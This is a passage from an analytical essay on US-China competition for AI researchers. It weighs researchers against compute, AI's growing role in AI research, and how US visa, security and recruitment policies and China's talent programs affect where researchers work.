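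Nobody has separated the effect of researchers from the effect of chips. The small gap between US and Chinese models shows that ten times the compute doesn't produce a proportionate lead, but it can't show that researchers matter as much as chips.

### Inventors and engineers

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the focus on frontier inventions is a mistake. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that technologies with uses across the economy, such as electricity and computers, shift power between countries mainly as ordinary firms adopt them, which takes decades. Adoption depends on a broad base of engineers who can fit the technology to each industry. Germany led much of late 19th-century science, but the United States trained a wider pool of mechanical engineers and spread new manufacturing methods further. Japan led in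 important branches of electronics in the 1980s, but the United States put computers to wider use.

If Ding is right, counts of NeurIPS authors measure the wrong people. Chinese policy already leans toward adoption. Panelists in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* agreed that the national plan plays down frontier AI and focuses on getting AI into factories, hospitals and other workplaces.

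Defenders of the trackers can reply that Ding's cases unfolded over decades, while a one-year lead might matter in cyberattacks or weapons even if the economy had barely changed. They can add that many elite researchers are professors, who train the engineers. These replies are stronger for military competition than for economic growth, where Ding's history seems the better guide. People are still central to Ding's argument, but mostly people whom the trackers don't count. Chips would still matter if Ding is right, because each use of a model takes compute. Huawei tries to compensate for weaker chips by linking thousands of them, but Asia Society says this helps speed up training much more than it helps lower the cost of running models.

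### When AI does the research

AI is also starting to do some of the researchers' work. Whitfill and Wu consider an AI that could fully replace a human researcher, and count a lab's labor as its human staff plus the copies of the AI its chips can run. If a lab had 1,000 researchers and enough chips for 9,000 equally good copies, hiring 10 percent more people would increase its labor by only 1 percent. The country with the most chips would then also have the most research labor.

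Labs disagree about how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute.

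A speed-up like Anthropic's doesn't yet make human researchers less valuable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that if AI can help with only some parts of research, a shortage of human labor can hold back the rest. The people who can do those remaining parts would be worth more, since each would direct more AI work. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks as AI improves. The value of a top researcher could therefore rise for some years before it falls. DeepSeek seems to be at the earlier stage, since Liang told investors that AI was already very useful in its research but still worked in tandem with people. But the number of AI assistants each researcher can direct still depends on the lab's supply of chips.

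## Can visa, security and recruitment policies change where researchers work?

However important researchers are compared with chips, a government can act on that importance only if its rules change where they work. US rules apply at several points in a researcher's career and affect different people at each point.

### A Chinese student's path through the US system

Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020, denies visas to Chinese graduate students and visiting researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion", a policy of sharing technology between civilian laboratories and the armed forces. The State Department has never published a list of these institutions, so applicants can't be sure whether their institution counts. In 2021 Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated that the rule could keep out 3,000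 to 5,000 graduate students a year across science and engineering. The Biden administration kept the rule, and it is apparently still in force, since 凤凰网 reports that Damien Ma was calling for its repeal in November 2026.

Chinese researchers can face uncertainty even after they get a US visa. In 2018 the State Department began limiting some Chinese graduate students in fields such as robotics to one-year visas. The visa only governs entry, so they can stay after it expires, but they need a new one to return from a conference or family visit abroad. Metz and Tan report that many Chinese researchers are wary of leaving in case officials don't let them back in. Several told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officers had confiscated and searched their devices or those of friends and colleagues. Official statements have also been inconsistent. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised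 to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, but by August Trump was talking of admitting 600,000 of them.

The China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage launched in November 2018, also reached researchers who had settled in the United States long before. Many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed Chinese funding or posts rather than stolen secrets. In 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases, only 19 of which included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Prosecutors charged the MIT engineer Gang Chen in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The department ended the program in February 2022.

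After graduating, a foreign scientist can usually work in the US for up to three years without a new visa. They then normally need an H-1B, a temporary work visa that an employer has to request. Companies compete in a lottery for 85,000 new H-1Bs a year, but universities are exempt. In September 2025 Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker from abroad, and a federal judge upheld the fee that December. The order was due to lapse after 12 months unless Trump extended it. The administration has since proposed a fee of $103,265, which was not yet final when Stan reported it in late September 2026.

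Immigration officials said in October 2025 that the $100,000 H-1B fee did not apply to people who switch to an H-1B from another status inside the United States. So a company can hire a Chinese student who has just finished a doctorate at Stanford without paying the fee, but must pay it to bring over a comparable graduate from Tsinghua. Google can easily afford the fee for someone it badly wants, but a university department often can't.

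Most H-1B workers are not elite researchers. The government approves roughly 400,000 petitions a year, including renewals, mostly for programmers and other computer workers. About seven in ten H-1B workers come from India and one in eight from China. The talent trackers therefore provide little information about the program as a whole, and someone could consistently support both a high fee for ordinary programming jobs and an exemption for scientists.

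The last step is a green card, which grants permanent residence. Citizens of any one country can normally receive at most 7 percent of the employment-based green cards issued in a year, so Chinese applicants often wait for years. While they wait, they have a harder time changing employers or founding a company.

### What China offers

China mostly tries to recruit its own emigrants. RIETI's *China in Transition* dates the national strategy to the Thousand Talents Plan of 2008, which offered financial incentives to scientists abroad. Beijing, Shanghai and other cities added their own schemes, and officials also appealed to cultural identity and promoted the chance to take part in national development. China stopped publicizing Thousand Talents after American investigators began to treat membership as a warning sign. In 2023 Reuters reported that a successor, Qiming, was recruiting in sensitive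 fields such as chips and offering home-purchase subsidies and signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000).

Talent recruitment programs can work without attracting the very best people. Shi, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Science*, studied the branch of China's Thousand Talents program for young scientists. The recruits were strong researchers before they returned, but not in the top category. After returning, they published more than comparable scientists who stayed abroad, mainly as heads of their own laboratories, because they had more funding and larger teams. The study covers science in general rather than AI specifically.

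Chinese AI and chip companies also try to keep engineers by giving them shares, according to Stan. The state makes it harder to leave. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid trips to the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. These restrictions may keep people in China, but they also give Chinese researchers in the United States a reason not to return.

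China has had much less success with foreigners. The Straits Times reported in October 2026 that China had offered them research grants and a new visa for scientists, the K visa, over the past two years. Yet nearly all the top-tier researchers working in China took their first degree there, and some of the few exceptions are probably Chinese citizens. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) concludes that the recruitment drive has had limited success. It is too early to judge the K visa, because China introduced it in October 2025, after researchers had submitted their papers for that year's conference.

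### How much the policies move people

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence on students. It uses researchers' CVs to compare ethnically Chinese students with others as relations between the two countries worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, the Chinese students became 16 percent less likely to attend an American doctoral program, and those who did attend became 4 percent less likely to stay afterwards. In both cases they became more likely to go to another English-speaking country, which better opportunities in China would not explain. But the study covers science as a whole and stops before the 2020 proclamation. It also measures the effect of the whole political climate, so it can't isolate the effect of any one rule.

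The evidence on established scientists is weaker. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars circulated the survey, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. The paper also used publication records to track departures, which rose by 75 percent after the China Initiative began. About two-thirds of those who left went to China. This before-and-after comparison has no control group, and Chinese research budgets were growing at the same time.

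Scientists also began returning to China well before the Initiative. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* counts 31 returnees in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022, more than half of them from the United States. Top performers became about three percentage points more likely to return than weaker ones. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports that more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists left American posts for jobs in China in the first part of 2026. Both sources cover science in general, but most of the AI researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed in the United States.

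Limits on work visas can lead companies to hire skilled workers abroad instead of bringing them to the United States. Britta Glennon, an economist at the Wharton School, compared American multinationals that relied heavily on H-1B workers with others that relied on them less, after Congress let the annual cap fall in 2004 and after the visa lotteries of 2007 and 2008. The average company hired 0.4 workers abroad for each visa it failed to get, and the most international companies hired 0.9. Much of this hiring was in Canada, India and China. Glennon studied skilled workers of all kinds, not AI researchers specifically, but an AI company that responded the same way might employ a researcher in Beijing, where Chinese rivals could more easily hire that person away.

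### Visas or better jobs?

Ma calls the shift of top-tier researchers toward China both a push and a pull, and describes the Chinese AI industry as "formidable" (*China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers*, The News International, 2026).

China's retention rate rose fastest between 2019 and 2022. The visa proclamation and the China Initiative fall in that period, but so does the pandemic, when travel between the US and China almost stopped. Even in late 2025, daily flights were below 30 percent of their earlier level, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. The H-1B fee can't have contributed to the rise, because Trump announced it months after the NeurIPS 2025 deadline.

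The size of the change also suggests that visas were not the only cause. The share of Chinese-origin top-tier researchers at American institutions fell from 56 percent in 2019 to roughly 25 percent in 2025. A 16 percent drop, which is what Flynn and Glennon's team found for doctoral students, would have brought it only to about 47 percent. Tensions worsened after their data end, so policy may have had a much larger effect than this, but the growth of Chinese doctoral programs and companies probably explains a good part of the rest. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that five or ten years ago, China had few places to work at the forefront of AI. Now Chinese researchers can do so without moving across the world or working in a second language.

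Researchers' own accounts of why they move are mixed. Song-Chun Zhu, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to lead an AI institute in Beijing, told the Guardian that China had offered him resources he could never get in the United States. Many Chinese founders see better opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley, according to CNA's *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). But CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* notes that some returning scientists blame biased enforcement of espionage laws. Yao Shunyu wrote that he left Anthropic partly because its executives had publicly called China a serious security threat, though Metz and Tan report that he went to Google, another American company. Such public explanations are weak evidence, since a scientist with a new post in Beijing has good reason to praise it.

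Policy seems to matter most to people who have not yet built a career in the United States, because they have less to give up by going elsewhere and the 2020 proclamation applies directly to them. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, a Singapore-based analyst, expects elite researchers and founders to keep moving across borders while students and mid-career engineers move less. Li worries that "the tacit layer", the know-how that people carry with them, would then stop moving. This can't yet be tested for the latest measures because, as IANS notes, many of the researchers in Carnegie's study chose to come to America years before the recent visa restrictions and cuts in research funding.

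### The security case for restriction

Advocates of restriction argue that the United States is training people who will build its rival's technology. One such person is Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded the Chinese company Moonshot AI. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, made the argument in a March 2025 letter to Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and four other universities. He called the student visa system "a Trojan horse for Beijing" and asked for details of their Chinese students' research and funding. *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, an article in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, makes a related complaint. It recalls that in 2021 American researchers dominated work on making AI systems robust to attack, and almost no papers came from China.

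Some researchers have also stolen secrets. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Between 2022 and 2023 Ding copied to a personal account more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. The case shows that an insider can pass on part of the American advantage in compute, as well as ideas about models, but it doesn't show how common such theft is. Better controls inside Google might have stopped Ding. According to prosecutors, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office to hide that he was in China.

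Most know-how leaves lawfully, so prosecutors cannot stop it. Kim's *Coming Home* describes Wang Huanyu, who spent three years on Apple's chip development team and in December 2024 moved to a university in Wuhan tasked with reducing China's dependence on foreign semiconductors. Wang is a chip engineer, but an AI researcher could do the same. Only a rule keeping such people out of American labs would prevent such moves.

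Such a rule would mostly exclude people who would have stayed. Had the United States barred the 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang traced, it would have lost 87 to keep ten from working in China, and some of the ten would presumably have become good researchers without an American degree. CSET found in 2022 that about 90 percent of Chinese PhD graduates across science and engineering usually stay. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, Simon (2026) uses the term "capture effect" to describe how the United States attracts strong students, keeps many through their most productive years and gets the research and companies they produce. American universities would also struggle to replace the excluded students, since international students earned nearly 60 percent of AI-related PhDs at American universities in the past decade, according to NSPC Batten (2026).

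Counting the researchers who leave doesn't fully answer the security case, since one Yang Zhilin may matter more than dozens of ordinary graduates. It also matters who benefits from the work of those who leave. Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*. They matched American science and engineering dissertations from 1980 to 2019 with their authors' later papers, and used the addresses on those papers to see who had moved abroad. About 10 percent had left within five years and 25 percent within 15. Among those whose dissertations concerned AI, 20 to 30 percent left within 15 years.

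These rates look worse than CSET's. Foreigners make up a little over 40 percent of the graduates, so if nearly all the leavers were foreign, more than half of the foreign graduates would have left within 15 years. But the sample includes only people with at least five papers. Someone who joins an American company and stops publishing drops out of the sample, which probably inflates the leaving rate. The sample also covers all nationalities, and Chinese graduates have historically stayed more than most. By the study's percentages, only about 2 percent of recent graduates moved to China within five years.

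Shvadron and colleagues then counted how often each country's patents cited the scientists' papers. For scientists who left, American patent holders made about 70 percent of the citations to work published before the move and 50 percent of those to work published afterwards. The destination country's share rose from 2 to 10 percent. By this measure, the United States used the later work five times as much as the destination country did.

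However, patents are a poor guide to frontier AI. Companies keep many of their methods secret and publish others without patenting them, and Moonshot's models could strengthen China even if no patent ever cited Yang's papers. An average over all fields also can't rule out a few transfers with serious military consequences. The study does undercut the idea that training foreigners mainly benefits other countries, but it is much less reassuring about the people Moolenaar worries about.

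### Competing proposals

Ma wants to repeal the 2020 proclamation because rapid American progress in AI depends heavily on top researchers from China. Repeal would affect the student stage, where most of the loss seems to occur, and a president could do it without Congress. Its effect on AI is uncertain, since nobody outside the government knows how many of the barred students would have become top-tier researchers. Repeal would also reopen entry to people from universities that work closely with the Chinese military.

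Sheehan and Zhuang propose an "all of the above" strategy: better preparation in American high schools, more research grants, more certainty about visas, and making the United States a place where researchers from China want to live. Visa certainty could help within a year or two. Better schooling would take a decade or more to produce researchers, but it is the only one of these measures that would make the country less dependent on foreign talent.

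Some proposals would create a faster immigration route only for the relevant scientists. The National Security Commission on AI recommended in 2021 giving a green card to anyone who earns a science or engineering doctorate at an accredited American university. The O-1 visa for people of "extraordinary ability" already lets established researchers avoid the H-1B lottery. Such routes address the objection that most H-1B workers aren't elite, and they might help to keep graduates who are already in the country. They don't help a 22-year-old in Beijing who can't get a student visa. If the law named AI, many applicants would also describe their work as AI to qualify.

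Supporters of tighter vetting disagree about how far to go. Some House Republicans introduced a bill in 2025 to deny student visas to all Chinese citizens. A rule proposed in 2026 could sharply restrict federally funded research with China, and critics quoted in *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, warn of a "near-complete decoupling". ChinaFile's *The Right Way to Bring Chinese STEM Talent Back to the U.S* (2021) argues that the first Trump administration had legitimate concerns about technology transfer but imposed restrictions far broader than necessary. Officials could instead examine each applicant's own military ties and proposed research, while laboratories restricted access to their most valuable files. The United States would then lose fewer of the people who tend to stay, and the access controls would also guard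 against thieves who aren't Chinese. Neither measure would stop a researcher with a clean record from learning a great deal and then taking a job in Beijing.
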